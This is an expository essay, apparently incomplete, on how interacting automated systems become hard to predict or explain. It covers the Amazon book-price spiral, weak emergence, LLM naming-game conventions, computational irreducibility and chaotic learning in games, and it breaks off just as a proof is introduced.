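# The Emergent Opacity of Interacting Automated Systems

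## Systems made of automated parts that react to one another

Emergent opacity is the difficulty of predicting what several automated systems will do together, or of explaining it or tracing its cause afterwards, even when people understand each system well on its own. It can arise wherever one program's output becomes another's input. For example, online sellers use software that resets their prices when a rival's price changes. Ranking systems learn from the clicks of people who saw only what an earlier ranking showed them. Companies have begun to deploy AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, and some of these interact with agents run by others.

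*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, argues that the failures of multi-agent systems "do not decompose across individual agents", so governance has to address the system as a whole. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) advises organisations to test for behaviour that arises from interaction even when each agent has already passed a safety evaluation. How well evaluations of individual agents predict their behaviour together probably varies a good deal from system to system. An old case with very simple parts is a useful place to begin, because every step can be worked out by hand.

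### A book about flies

In April 2011, a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 book on developmental biology by Peter Lawrence, was listed on Amazon for $23,698,655.93 plus $3.99 shipping. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), by the biologist Michael Eisen, describes how the price got that high. Earlier, a member of Eisen's lab had gone to buy the book and found fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. The new copies came from two established sellers, profnath and bordeebook, which counted against Eisen's first suspicion that the prices were a joke. The next day both prices were close to $2.8 million, and by that evening bordeebook was asking $3,536,675.57.

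The pattern was clear from the ratio of the two prices. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Each round therefore multiplied bordeebook's price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so a starting price of b became about b × 1.268ⁿ after n rounds. At that rate, prices double roughly every three rounds and grow tenfold in just under ten.

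The formula closely matches the recorded prices. Profnath's first observed price implies that bordeebook was then asking about $2,198,177. After two more rounds, the multipliers give $3,536,674, within two dollars of the figure that Eisen noted. After ten rounds, they give $23,698,690, which is $34 too high. Ten rounds also fits the dates, at one round a day, because January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), citing CNN, says Eisen watched the prices from 8 to 18 April. Nobody recorded when the prices began to climb, but reaching that level from $100 would have taken about 52 rounds, or seven and a half weeks.

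Against a rival with a fixed price, either rule would produce a stable price, a fraction of a percent below the rival's under the first rule and 27 percent above it under the second. When two sellers react to each other, prices spiral upwards if the product of their multipliers exceeds 1, as Eisen noted, so the outcome depends on both rules. Two sellers using the first rule would lower their prices by about a third of a percent per round, while two using the second would raise them by 61 percent per round, faster than the real pair did. Bordeebook's rule would have been harmless against a seller who undercut by 22 percent, but against profnath any markup above 0.17 percent was enough to start a spiral.

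In this case, each repricing rule is a *component*, meaning one algorithm, model or agent in a larger system. The *coupling* is the way one component's output becomes another's input. Here it ran through Amazon's public listings, where each seller's software could read the other's price. In systems of AI agents, it may run through a message, a call from one program to another or a file that both can edit. *Joint behaviour* is what the components do together over time, in this case a price path. A *component-level explanation* accounts for why one component produces its output from its input. For bordeebook, the complete explanation is one line ("multiply the other price by 1.270589"), and that rule does not produce a spiral on its own. The two sellers' rules together fully account for the spiral, which makes it a mild instance of weak emergence, where a property of the whole follows from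 the parts but only through their interactions.

### Four things an observer may lack

To call the book prices "opaque" is too coarse, because Eisen's ignorance was of several kinds and they did not lift together.

On the first day the prices looked random, but Eisen soon had both multipliers and could predict the next price to the fifth significant digit. Eisen then began to think about how somebody might exploit that. Nobody could have predicted the end of the climb from the rules, however. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, which neither rule could have produced. Bordeebook's price then changed to $134.97, again exactly what its multiplier required.

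The same two numbers were enough to explain how the outcome came about. Eisen also wanted to know why anyone would choose them. Profnath seemed to want the lowest price by a small margin. Bordeebook's choice was more puzzling, since a seller that always charges more should expect few sales. Eisen's preferred guess was that bordeebook had no copy and would have bought profnath's to fill an order, using the markup to cover the purchase. That remains a guess, but the explanation of the price path does not depend on it.

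Attribution is harder, even when all the facts are known. Reid and colleagues define it as assigning causal responsibility for an outcome to the agents, and the people or organisations behind them, whose actions produced it. Removing either seller's pricing rule would have stopped the climb, so neither rule was sufficient on its own. An investigator would therefore have no good reason to blame one seller over the other, but could easily identify the interaction between their rules as the cause. It is also uncertain who ended the episode. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) credited profnath with noticing, while UPI (2011) reported Eisen's view that an Amazon worker had probably corrected the prices by hand.

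The remaining ability is to foresee the effect of a change, and the formula does this well for some changes. Lowering both prices, as happened on 19 April, does not change the growth factor, so with both rules still in force, prices would start climbing again from the lower level. From $134.97, bordeebook's price would need about 51 rounds to regain its peak.

Eisen's data could not show how the prices would respond to some other changes. Suppose a third seller had listed a new copy at $50. If bordeebook's software tracked the cheapest new copy, its price would have fallen to about $64. If the software tracked only profnath's price, the new listing would not have affected bordeebook's price. Both rules fit every price that Eisen recorded, because no such seller appeared during that time. A rule inferred from past behaviour can predict more of the same behaviour perfectly and still predict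 the effects of an intervention poorly.

A price limit is the obvious remedy. Eisen remarked that neither seller's software had a sanity check, and repricing tools now commonly offer minimum and maximum prices. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) built a dashboard for an experiment, modelled on commercial ones. It also makes the user choose what happens when a price reaches the limit. The effects of this choice are easy to miss when looking at one seller's settings. If bordeebook's software had stopped at a maximum, the two book prices would have climbed to it and stayed there. If it had jumped to a minimum instead, they would have risen and crashed repeatedly.

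A person can have one of these four kinds of understanding without another. Somebody who saw only bordeebook's daily price could have predicted later prices from its growth of 26.8 percent a day without suspecting that a second program existed, and so without being able to explain the growth. The reverse also happens. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) uses the example of a ball on the peak of a gable roof. The physics is fully known, but a tiny difference in the starting position decides which side the ball rolls down, so an observer who can explain its descent afterwards may be unable to forecast it.

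### Opaque networks and secret rules

Most writing on opacity in AI concerns a single neural network, a mathematical function made of many simple units whose connection strengths, called weights, come from training. Stein and Raidl distinguish two problems. *Prediction opacity* is not knowing which real-world patterns the trained network has encoded. *Learning opacity* is not understanding how the weights changed during training, and it persists even for designers with full access to the process. Both problems concern the inside of one component. The booksellers' components had almost no internal workings, since each performed a single multiplication, but the outcome still surprised two established businesses.

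Progress on one problem therefore does not necessarily carry over to the other. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network by reverse-engineering its internal workings. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) acknowledges that such explanations may fall short for systems of several agents. It compares these systems to a flock of birds or a working marketplace, which may not be explainable by studying individual members. A system of interacting neural networks may also be opaque both in its parts and in its joint behaviour.

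Secrecy is a different problem, because disclosure would solve it. Both sellers' rules were private, which was part of Eisen's problem, but he could work them out from the public prices within days. Disclosure alone would not have been enough if one person had received profnath's rule and another bordeebook's, because someone needed both to multiply them together. That takes a moment with two fixed multipliers, but working out the combined effect of thousands of components that change as they run may require a research project.

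Opacity also depends on who is trying to understand the system. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which follows the work of Jenna Burrell, treats opacity as a relation between a system and its users rather than a property of the system alone. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) distinguishes three grades: "shallow" when the people a system affects do not know what it does, "standard" when the analysts do not know, and "deep" when the analysts cannot know. The book prices were opaque to Eisen in the standard sense for a day or two, and to casual shoppers for longer, but they were never deeply opaque to anyone.

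### Learning algorithms, AI agents and games

The booksellers' rules were fixed, but many automated systems get their rules from a *learning algorithm*, which adjusts a function using data. In supervised learning, which Stein and Raidl describe, each item of data pairs an input x with its correct answer y. The function f depends on a list of weights w, and a loss function scores its errors, for instance by the squared difference between y and f(x). The algorithm lowers the average loss by gradient descent, repeatedly replacing w with w − η∇L, where ∇L is the slope of the average loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Researchers check the result on data that they held back from training. In reinforcement learning there are no correct answers, and the algorithm adjusts the program to increase a reward, such as profit, that follows from the program's own actions.

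If bordeebook's software had learned from its sales in this way, 1.270589 would have been the temporary value of a weight, and Eisen's formula would have held only until the next update. Some sellers let learning algorithms set prices, but Hillenbrand and colleagues note that fixed if-then rules remain far more common in online retail.

Reid and colleagues define an *AI agent* built on a language model as a model inside a loop. The model produces a plan for the next step, surrounding software (the "harness") turns that plan into an action, such as running a program or sending a message, and the result goes back to the model as new input. "Plan" here means output that would count as planning if a person had written it. One design can run as many instances, each with its own context, so a single flaw may recur across many agents. In consultations with industry up to mid-2026, Reid and colleagues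 found no organisation that deliberately connected different agents across several business functions, and agents were rarely designed to coordinate at all. Coding tools that hand sub-tasks to worker agents were an exception. Agents working for different employees could also interact by accident through a shared document, calendar or codebase.

Economists and computer scientists often analyse such encounters as *games*. A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* includes in its definition of the field the possibility that no player intended the outcome. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. In symbols, uᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ*) for every player i and every alternative sᵢ, where uᵢ is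 player i's payoff, sᵢ* is player i's equilibrium strategy, and s₋ᵢ* is the other players' equilibrium strategies.

In the experimental market of Hillenbrand and colleagues, for example, two sellers with no costs each choose a whole-number price from 2 to 10. The cheaper one sells a single unit, and a coin toss decides ties. If they meet only once and both ask 10, each expects to earn 5, but either could ask 9 and earn 9 for certain. Undercutting by 1 also raises a seller's expected earnings at every other shared price down to 3. At 2, neither can go lower and a seller who goes higher sells nothing, so both asking 2 is the equilibrium.

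The outcome changes when each seller commits to a pricing program that runs for 50 periods. If one seller's program starts at 10 and then matches the other seller's price, the other seller can stay at 9 and earn 9 for a period or two, but will then average 4.5, which is less than the 5 available from staying at 10. Hillenbrand and colleagues reduced the possible programs to 67,068 distinct ones, computed the expected profits for every pairing, and found that any constant price from 2 to 10 can be an equilibrium. In some equilibria, prices cycle. An observer who knew all the rules, and knew that both sellers played perfectly, still could not predict the price. In the experiment, average prices were highest when the dashboard offered participants a ready-made program that matched the other seller's price.

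The book spiral was not an equilibrium of any sensible game between booksellers. Bordeebook's rule always set its price above profnath's, so profnath could have stopped raising its price at a level some laboratory would pay and sold the book. The encyclopedia article *Game Theory* says that when play is out of equilibrium, either a player has chosen a suboptimal strategy or somebody has misperceived the situation. Eisen's account suggests that both sellers were inattentive. An analyst who had assumed two alert, profit-seeking sellers would have ruled out a price of $23 million from the start.

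## Weak emergence and why explaining the parts may not explain the whole

Anyone who knew both booksellers' rules could multiply them together and calculate the price for any later day. Many systems of interacting parts have no such formula, as far as anyone knows, and the only way to find out what they will do is to let them run. The philosopher Mark Bedau called this *weak emergence*.

Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, considers a system of small parts and a rule that turns their states at one moment into their states at the next. A *macrostate* is a property of the whole that consists entirely of facts about the parts, such as an average or a pattern. It is weakly emergent if someone could derive it from the rule and the external conditions "but only by simulation", which means applying the rule repeatedly and checking the result. The external conditions include the starting state and,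 in an open or random system, every outside event and chance outcome along the way.

Bedau's simplest example is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell survives if two or three were. Some patterns can be predicted without simulation. A two-by-two block of living cells never changes, because each of its cells has three living neighbours and no dead cell nearby has more than two. The R pentomino has only one more living cell, but it takes 1,103 steps to settle down. Bedau knew of no way to show that it stops growing except to run it. The stronger claim that no shortcut exists is called computational irreducibility.

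By this definition, the price of *The Making of a Fly* was at most a borderline case, because a formula gives it directly.

*Strong emergence* is a bolder idea. In the version Bedau takes from the philosopher Timothy O'Connor, a strongly emergent property depends on the parts but also acts on them with a causal power that does not come from their own activity. Bedau finds this "uncomfortably like magic" and sees little sign that any science uses it. Interacting programs are no evidence for it, since every output comes from some program running on some input.

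Surprise is different from weak emergence because it depends on the observer and wears off. Most random starting grids in the Game of Life soon produce a glider, a five-cell pattern that travels diagonally. Someone who has watched a thousand grids will expect a glider from the next one, but will usually still have to run it to find out whether one appears. By contrast, the $23 million book price astonished people even though one multiplication accounts for it.

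### Sums and near-independence

Some properties of a whole really are just sums. The mass of a machine is the total mass of its parts, however somebody arranges them. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, treats such *aggregative* properties as the limiting case in which organisation makes no difference. Four conditions define them:

- The property stays the same when parts change places or similar parts replace them.
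- Adding or removing parts changes only its amount.
- It survives taking the system apart and putting it back together.
- The parts do not reinforce or inhibit one another in ways that affect it.

Four booksellers, two using profnath's rule and two using bordeebook's, could each watch one other seller. If sellers with different rules watch each other in pairs, prices in both pairs climb as the real ones did. If sellers with the same rule watch each other, prices slowly fall in the profnath pair and climb even faster in the bordeebook pair. The number of listings is aggregative because it is four in both cases, but the price path is not, because it depends on who watches whom.

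Very few properties meet all four conditions exactly, and Wimsatt warns that approximations can make a system look more aggregative than it is. For example, an engineer who makes small changes to two components may find that their effects add together, and wrongly expect the same of large changes.

Studying parts separately often works anyway, and Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, explained why in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He describes a well-insulated building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within a room even out in hours, but the rooms take days. An engineer studying one room can ignore the others over a few hours, and over days needs to know only their average temperatures. Simon called such a system *nearly decomposable*.

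Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, express this mathematically. Suppose the system's state x changes by x(t+1) = (D + εC)x(t), where the matrix D contains the links within each group of parts, C contains the links between groups, and ε is small. For times much shorter than 1/ε, the links between groups have little effect. Later, each group has settled into its own internal pattern, so a single variable can represent it.

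The booksellers were about as far from near decomposability as two components can be. Neither seller's new price depended on its own previous one, so the price dynamics came entirely from the interaction between them. By contrast, two AI agents that work in separate departments and exchange one message a week would probably be nearly decomposable, and testing each one separately should predict most of what they do.

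### The argument in four premises

These ideas support an argument that explaining components is not enough:

1. People explain components in isolation, or for inputs that they have chosen.
2. In the joint system, each component's inputs are other components' outputs.
3. The joint behaviour is not a sum of the components' separate behaviours.
4. Deriving it therefore means working through the interactions, which yields no short account.

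The conclusion is that explaining the components does not give an understanding of the whole. Premise 4 draws on Bedau's remark that a derivation by simulation may contain too much accidental detail for anyone to survey.

### A naming game between language models

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in Science Advances in 2025) is a fair test of the argument because it measured both single agents and groups. The groups usually had 24 agents, all running the same language model. At each step, a program picked two agents at random and asked each to choose a letter. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. Each agent's prompt listed its last five encounters and described a two-player game, without mentioning a group. The program shuffled the order of the letters every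 time so that a letter's position in the list could not favour it.

Groups running three of the four models agreed on one of ten letters by about the fifteenth round, while groups running the older Llama 2 took longer. The researchers then cut the choice to two letters, Q and M, to trace where preferences came from. They also tested how firmly groups held to each letter. To groups that had already agreed, they added "committed" agents that always gave the other letter.

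| Model | Single agents choosing M with no memory | Groups settling on M, out of 40 | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 | 6 (group of 48) | 1 (group of 48) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 | 16 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 | 5 | 5 |

None of the single-agent figures differs significantly from an even split, over 5,000 to 10,000 trials per model. If groups had no preference either, about 20 of 40 runs should have settled on M. The results for the three Llama models are far outside what chance would produce. The Claude result is much weaker, since 40 fair coin tosses give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8 percent of the time. Five committed agents could also overturn either letter in the Claude groups, so there is no sign there that M was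 stronger. The choice of letters matters too, since Llama 3 groups choosing between F and J settled on F in 24 of 40 runs, which could easily be luck.

In Llama 3.1, the preference for M appears at an agent's third encounter. An agent that has matched its partner once repeats its letter 99.4 percent of the time, and one that has failed once switches 97.3 percent of the time. The preference shows mainly after two failures in a row. An agent that played M and then Q, and met the other letter both times, next chooses M with probability 0.85, while an agent with the opposite history chooses Q with probability only 0.45. Across the eight most likely memories, the average probability of choosing M is 0.563, and these two histories account for nearly four fifths of the amount above 0.5. Agents then meet M more often, succeed with it more often and repeat it, until the whole group uses it.

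Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the groups organised themselves. The simulation code narrows an agent's options to the last word that matched, which makes agreement easier, and the models may have read about such games in training. When Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, most recognised it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) report in their *Reply* that every model they asked assumed a single opponent. They add that the group would have ended up divided if pairs had rigidly kept their first successful letter.

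The critique mainly concerns how groups reach agreement. Advice to repeat whatever worked applies equally to Q and M, so it cannot explain why all 40 groups chose M. Training data presumably explains why Llama 3.1 reacts unevenly to two failures, but this unevenness is a property of the individual model, and testing the model with an empty memory does not reveal it.

All four models are now old. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) studied a different task with newer models, including GPT-5 mini, and found that the majority's influence stayed stable or increased slightly as groups grew from 20 agents to 500.

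### Objections to each premise

Premise 1 describes common practice, but nothing prevents people from explaining a component more fully. With two words and a memory of five encounters, an agent can be in (4⁶ − 1)/3 = 1,365 different memory states. In a follow-up with other models and words, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured the probability of each word in every state. "Individually unbiased" meant only that an agent had no preference in one of these states, the empty memory it has before meeting anyone.

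A full table still does not show which states matter, because the group determines how often each state occurs. After one encounter, Llama 3.1 agents in the original experiment chose Q 51.3 percent of the time and M 48.7 percent, so a forecast based on that stage would have wrongly predicted Q.

Premise 2 holds to some degree in any coupled system, so the strength of the coupling is what matters. The coupling was very strong in the naming game, since an agent's memory consisted of its encounters with others. Many current deployments may be closer to Simon's building, since Reid and colleagues found that companies rarely design their agents to coordinate. However, a system can stop being nearly decomposable if a company adds a shared file or lets agents message each other more often, even when no agent changes.

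Premise 3 is true of most interesting cases but proves little by itself, because a joint behaviour can be easy to understand even when it is not the sum of separate behaviours. For example, the booksellers' multipliers combined by multiplication, and taking logarithms turns their product into a sum.

Premise 4 is the weakest. Bedau concedes that claims of weak emergence, including the one about the R pentomino, usually rest on experience rather than proof. The whole may also have a short description even where every derivation from the parts is long. Bedau's example is how often random grids produce gliders, which anyone can measure and state in a line. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, goes further and argues that a macrostate counts as weakly emergent only if it is also compressible, meaning that it has a shorter description. On that view, weak emergence guarantees a short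 description of the whole, but there may be no short way to derive it from the parts.

Explanations of the components alone are incomplete because they leave out the coupling between components. A defender of component-level explanation might also reject this conclusion, arguing that the parts and their coupling are all there is to know. The parts and their coupling do produce the outcome. When Flint and colleagues replaced the language models with their stored tables of probabilities, simulated groups behaved much as groups of real models did. But a defender who appeals to the coupling already accepts that explaining the components is not enough.

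A reader can also have a complete description of a system without understanding its behaviour. Between the words "straight" and "gay", single Llama 3.1 agents leaned towards "straight", while groups of six or more favoured "gay". The 1,365 probabilities and the rule for pairing agents imply that reversal, but few people could see it by reading them. Simon accepted that the whole can follow from the parts and still be hard to infer from them, writing that "an in-principle reductionist may be at the same time a pragmatic" holist.

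Another objection is that "emergent" is only a label for what nobody has worked out yet. Bedau replies that the definition depends on whether a derivation without simulation exists, not on whether anyone knows of one. Even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to simulate the R pentomino. This answers the objection in principle, but in practice few people who call a behaviour emergent can show that no shortcut exists, so the label may last only until somebody finds one. In the naming game, for example, Flint Ashery and colleagues had written that the collective bias was "not easily deducible from analyzing isolated agents". Within a year or so, the follow-up had a mean-field theory, in which each agent reacts to an average of the others, that predicted the outcome in large groups from the measured tables.

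The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one it states. Explanations of components in isolation can miss what the components do together, and a description that includes their interactions may be enough to compute the outcome but not to understand it. Whether a short explanation exists must be determined separately for each system.

### The case for explaining agentic systems as wholes

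In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI agents that plan, use tools and work together. They accept that existing methods can explain individual modules, but argue that these explanations do not combine to explain why a whole system failed. One method may highlight pixels in an image, another may highlight words in a prompt, and a log may list actions, but there is no common scale for comparing them. An error may also surface long after it occurs. In their hypothetical example, a perception mistake at one step distorts reasoning two steps later, affects the choice of tool at the fourth step and causes a failure at the seventh. When many users' requests run at once, investigators may face thousands of explanations and not know which matter.

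Zhu and colleagues' most precise argument concerns SHAP, a popular method for dividing credit for a model's output among its inputs. SHAP considers all 2ⁿ combinations of n inputs and credits each input with the average difference it makes when added to the others. They point out that this method fails when applied to the stages of an agent, because an agent without perception or planning usually cannot run.

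The objection to SHAP holds for a strict pipeline, where the system succeeds only when all n stages are present. A stage makes a difference only when it is added last, so each receives exactly 1/n of the credit, however well or badly it was built. In a three-stage system, each stage gets a third. But an engineer could replace a stage with a simpler working version instead of removing it, and every combination would then run. The argument therefore shows that SHAP fails when stages are removed, but not whether it would work when they are replaced.

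The broader claim, that failures of agentic systems cannot be reduced to component-level explanations, remains an assertion because the paper is a review with no experiment, although its conclusion says that the analysis "demonstrates" this limit. Its seven-step example suggests the opposite, since an investigator with a record of what each step passed to the next could link the separate explanations into a chain. The investigator would need information about how the steps are coupled, but not necessarily a new kind of explanation. Zhu and colleagues propose building benchmarks with engineered failures, whose causes researchers would know in advance. Running component-level and system-level methods on the same failures would show whether system-level methods find causes that component-level methods miss.

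## Computational irreducibility: when there is no shortcut to the outcome

Bedau knew of no way to predict the R pentomino except to run it, but that does not prove there is no shortcut. In 1985 the physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed that many systems have no shortcut. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, trace the idea to Wolfram's work on simple grid-based programs. In the original version, a system is *computationally irreducible* if the only way to learn its state after n steps is to carry out all n steps.

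Zwirn and Delahaye find this wording too strict. A program might compute something slightly different from the system's state at every step and correct the difference at the end. Such a program would not be a shortcut, even though it never passes through the system's own states. The wording is also unclear about single cases, since a program can "predict" one known state just by printing it.

Zwirn and Delahaye therefore define irreducibility in terms of programs that work for every n. A system is irreducible if every such program must produce, in order, data from which one fixed helper program can quickly recover each earlier state. If the fastest step-by-step simulation takes time T(n), "quickly" means in a time that becomes negligible compared with T(n)/n, the average time per step. They prove that no program for an irreducible system can be faster than the simulation by more than a constant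 factor. Constant-factor speedups do not count as shortcuts, because a programmer can usually get one by packing more work into each step.

### Two rules worked by hand

The standard test cases are *elementary cellular automata*. Each is a row of cells holding 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

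Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1. Under Rule 110, a 0 takes the value of the cell to its right, and a 1 stays 1 unless both its neighbours are 1. Starting from a single 1, they give these rows:

| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 11 |
| 2 | 10001 | 111 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 11111 |
| 5 | 10100000101 | 110001 |
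| 6 | 1000100010001 | 1110011 |
| 7 | 101010101010101 | 11010111 |

When Rule 90 starts from a single 1, a formula gives every cell in row n. If every second cell is numbered k = 0, 1, 2 and so on from the left, cell k is 1 when the binomial coefficient "n choose k" is odd, and all other cells are 0. The coefficient is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k lines up with a 1 in the binary form of n. Anyone can therefore find a cell in row 1,000,000 by comparing two binary numbers of at most twenty digits, while running the rule to reach that row would take about a trillion cell updates. Since 1,000,000 has seven 1s in binary, the row contains 2⁷ = 128 ones among its 2,000,001 cells. Other starting rows are hardly more difficult, because the patterns from separate 1s overlap, and two 1s that land on the same cell cancel.

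Nobody knows a comparable formula for Rule 110, and there is reason to doubt that one exists. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is *universal*, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation a computer can. Small moving patterns carry the data and change one another when they collide.

Universality comes close to proving irreducibility. Zwirn and Delahaye show that no shortcut can speed up an efficient universal computer by more than a small factor, which grows only with the square of a logarithm. A larger speedup would apply to every program the computer can run, but complexity theorists have proved that some programs cannot run that much faster. Zwirn and Delahaye's result does not rule out shortcuts for particular starting rows, such as the single 1 in the table.

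Experts disagree about whether Rule 110 has been proved irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, call it the only elementary automaton proved irreducible. Zwirn and Delahaye, who use a stricter definition, list it as a candidate alongside Rule 30 and the sequence of prime numbers. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, treat irreducibility as a matter of what people know, since no one has found a shortcut for Rule 30 or shown that none exists. In practice, most claims of irreducibility mean only that no one has found a shortcut.

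### Chaos, irreducibility and undecidability

Writers often confuse irreducibility with two other limits on prediction. One is *chaos*, in which small errors grow exponentially until the forecast is useless. A classic example repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). If x = sin²θ, each step doubles θ, so the value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ). That formula is a shortcut to any chosen accuracy, but each step doubles any error in θ. An error of one part in ten billion grows to the size of the whole range in about 33 steps. Prediction fails here because the forecaster doesn't know the starting value exactly enough, even though a fast method exists.

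An irreducible system is hard to predict because of the amount of computation required, even when the forecaster knows the rule and every starting cell exactly. For example, anyone can determine the millionth row of Rule 110 with certainty by computing a million rows.

*Undecidability* concerns questions with no time limit. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the given program eventually stops on that input. Running the program reveals the answer if it stops, but a program still running after a billion steps might stop on the next one. Rule 110 can imitate any computer, so there is also no general method for deciding whether its rows will ever contain a given pattern.

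An undecidable problem can still have many easy cases. Israeli and Goldenfeld point out that Rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, because no row leads to it. The answer to "will 01010 appear after the start?" is therefore no for every starting row.

Undecidability also requires unlimited memory. A ring of 300 Rule 110 cells has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so it must eventually repeat a state and then cycle forever. Running it until it repeats would answer any question about its future, so every such question is decidable, though in the worst case no computer could finish the run.

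None of these limits applied to the book prices. They could be calculated with a formula, and a 1 percent error in the starting price would have remained a 1 percent error however high the prices went.

### Learning players that never settle

Games bring these ideas closer to pricing programs and AI agents. A player's *regret* is how much more it would have earned by always playing the single best action, given what the others did. Over T rounds it is

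R(T) = maxₐ Σₜ u(a, s₋ᵢ(t)) − Σₜ u(sᵢ(t), s₋ᵢ(t)),

where u is the player's payoff, a is a fixed action, sᵢ(t) is what the player did in round t and s₋ᵢ(t) is what the others did. A *no-regret* algorithm makes R(T)/T shrink towards zero or below.

*Multiplicative weights* is a widely studied algorithm of this kind. As *Game Manipulators* (2023) describes it, each action starts with the same weight. After each round, the algorithm multiplies the weight of each action by 1 + ηm, where m is the action's payoff and η is a small step size. It then chooses actions with probabilities in proportion to their weights. As the steps become very small, this turns into the *replicator dynamic*, which biologists also use to model competing species:

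dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ((Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx).

Here xᵢ is the probability of action i, A is the table of payoffs, (Ax)ᵢ is what action i earns against an opponent playing x, and xᵀAx is the average payoff. Actions that earn more than average become more common. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, suppose both players choose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper then earns 0.25, scissors −0.25 and rock 0, while the average is 0. Paper becomes more common and scissors less so, so rock soon earns less than average.

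Low regret limits how badly a player can do over time, but it doesn't determine the path that play follows. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021) proved in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* that the replicator dynamic can approximate almost any smooth dynamical system to any accuracy. Their example is the Lorenz attractor, a well-known example of chaos, and average regret still falls in proportion to 1/T, where T is the length of play.

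That game was built to be chaotic, but much simpler ones can be chaotic too. *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007) quotes a 2002 study by Sato, Akiyama and Farmer of two players learning a generalised form of rock-paper-scissors. When one player's gain was always the other's loss, the researchers found Hamiltonian chaos, the kind that occurs in mechanical systems without friction. Some starting points led to simple paths and others to complex ones. In *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty (2023) added mistakes to the learning process and found that these could cause chaos in some cases and, in others, suppress it and bring play to a Nash equilibrium.

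To find out how common such behaviour is, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, studied games with randomly drawn payoffs. Each player keeps a score Q for every action and updates it by

Q(t + 1) = (1 − α)Q(t) + expected payoff,

then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ). The parameter α sets how fast players forget, and β sets how strongly they favour high scores. Another parameter, Γ, sets how far the players' interests agree. It is −1 when the payoffs always sum to zero and positive when players tend to gain together.

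When α/β is large, play settles at a single resting point. When it is small, meaning that players have long memories or react strongly, the result depends on Γ, which measures how closely the players' interests align. Play tends to be chaotic if their interests are opposed, and settles at one of several resting points if their interests are shared. In one chaotic three-player game with 20 actions each, the probability of an action varied by a factor of up to 10²⁰. Some other games looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled, so an observer could easily conclude too early that a game is permanently chaotic.

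The range of settings with a single resting point shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows. Sanders and colleagues derived this mainly from a calculation for games with very many actions, because simulation becomes impractical. A game with ten players and ten actions each already has a hundred billion payoffs. Players with shared interests still settle down outside that range, although the result is sometimes taken to mean that chaos is normal in large games.

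Random payoffs also differ from those in most markets. In these games, the payoff for one combination of actions is unrelated to the payoff for any other. In the pricing game of Hillenbrand and colleagues, by contrast, a seller that is already the cheapest and cuts its price from 9 to 8 always earns 1 less. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) finds chaos even with two players and two actions, but notes that real players would probably change how they learn as the game went on. The random games show that many-player learning can easily fail to settle, but not how often this happens in real markets.

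### A game that can run any program

Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, went beyond chaos and proved that the replicator dynamic can imitate a universal computer. The proof has four steps:

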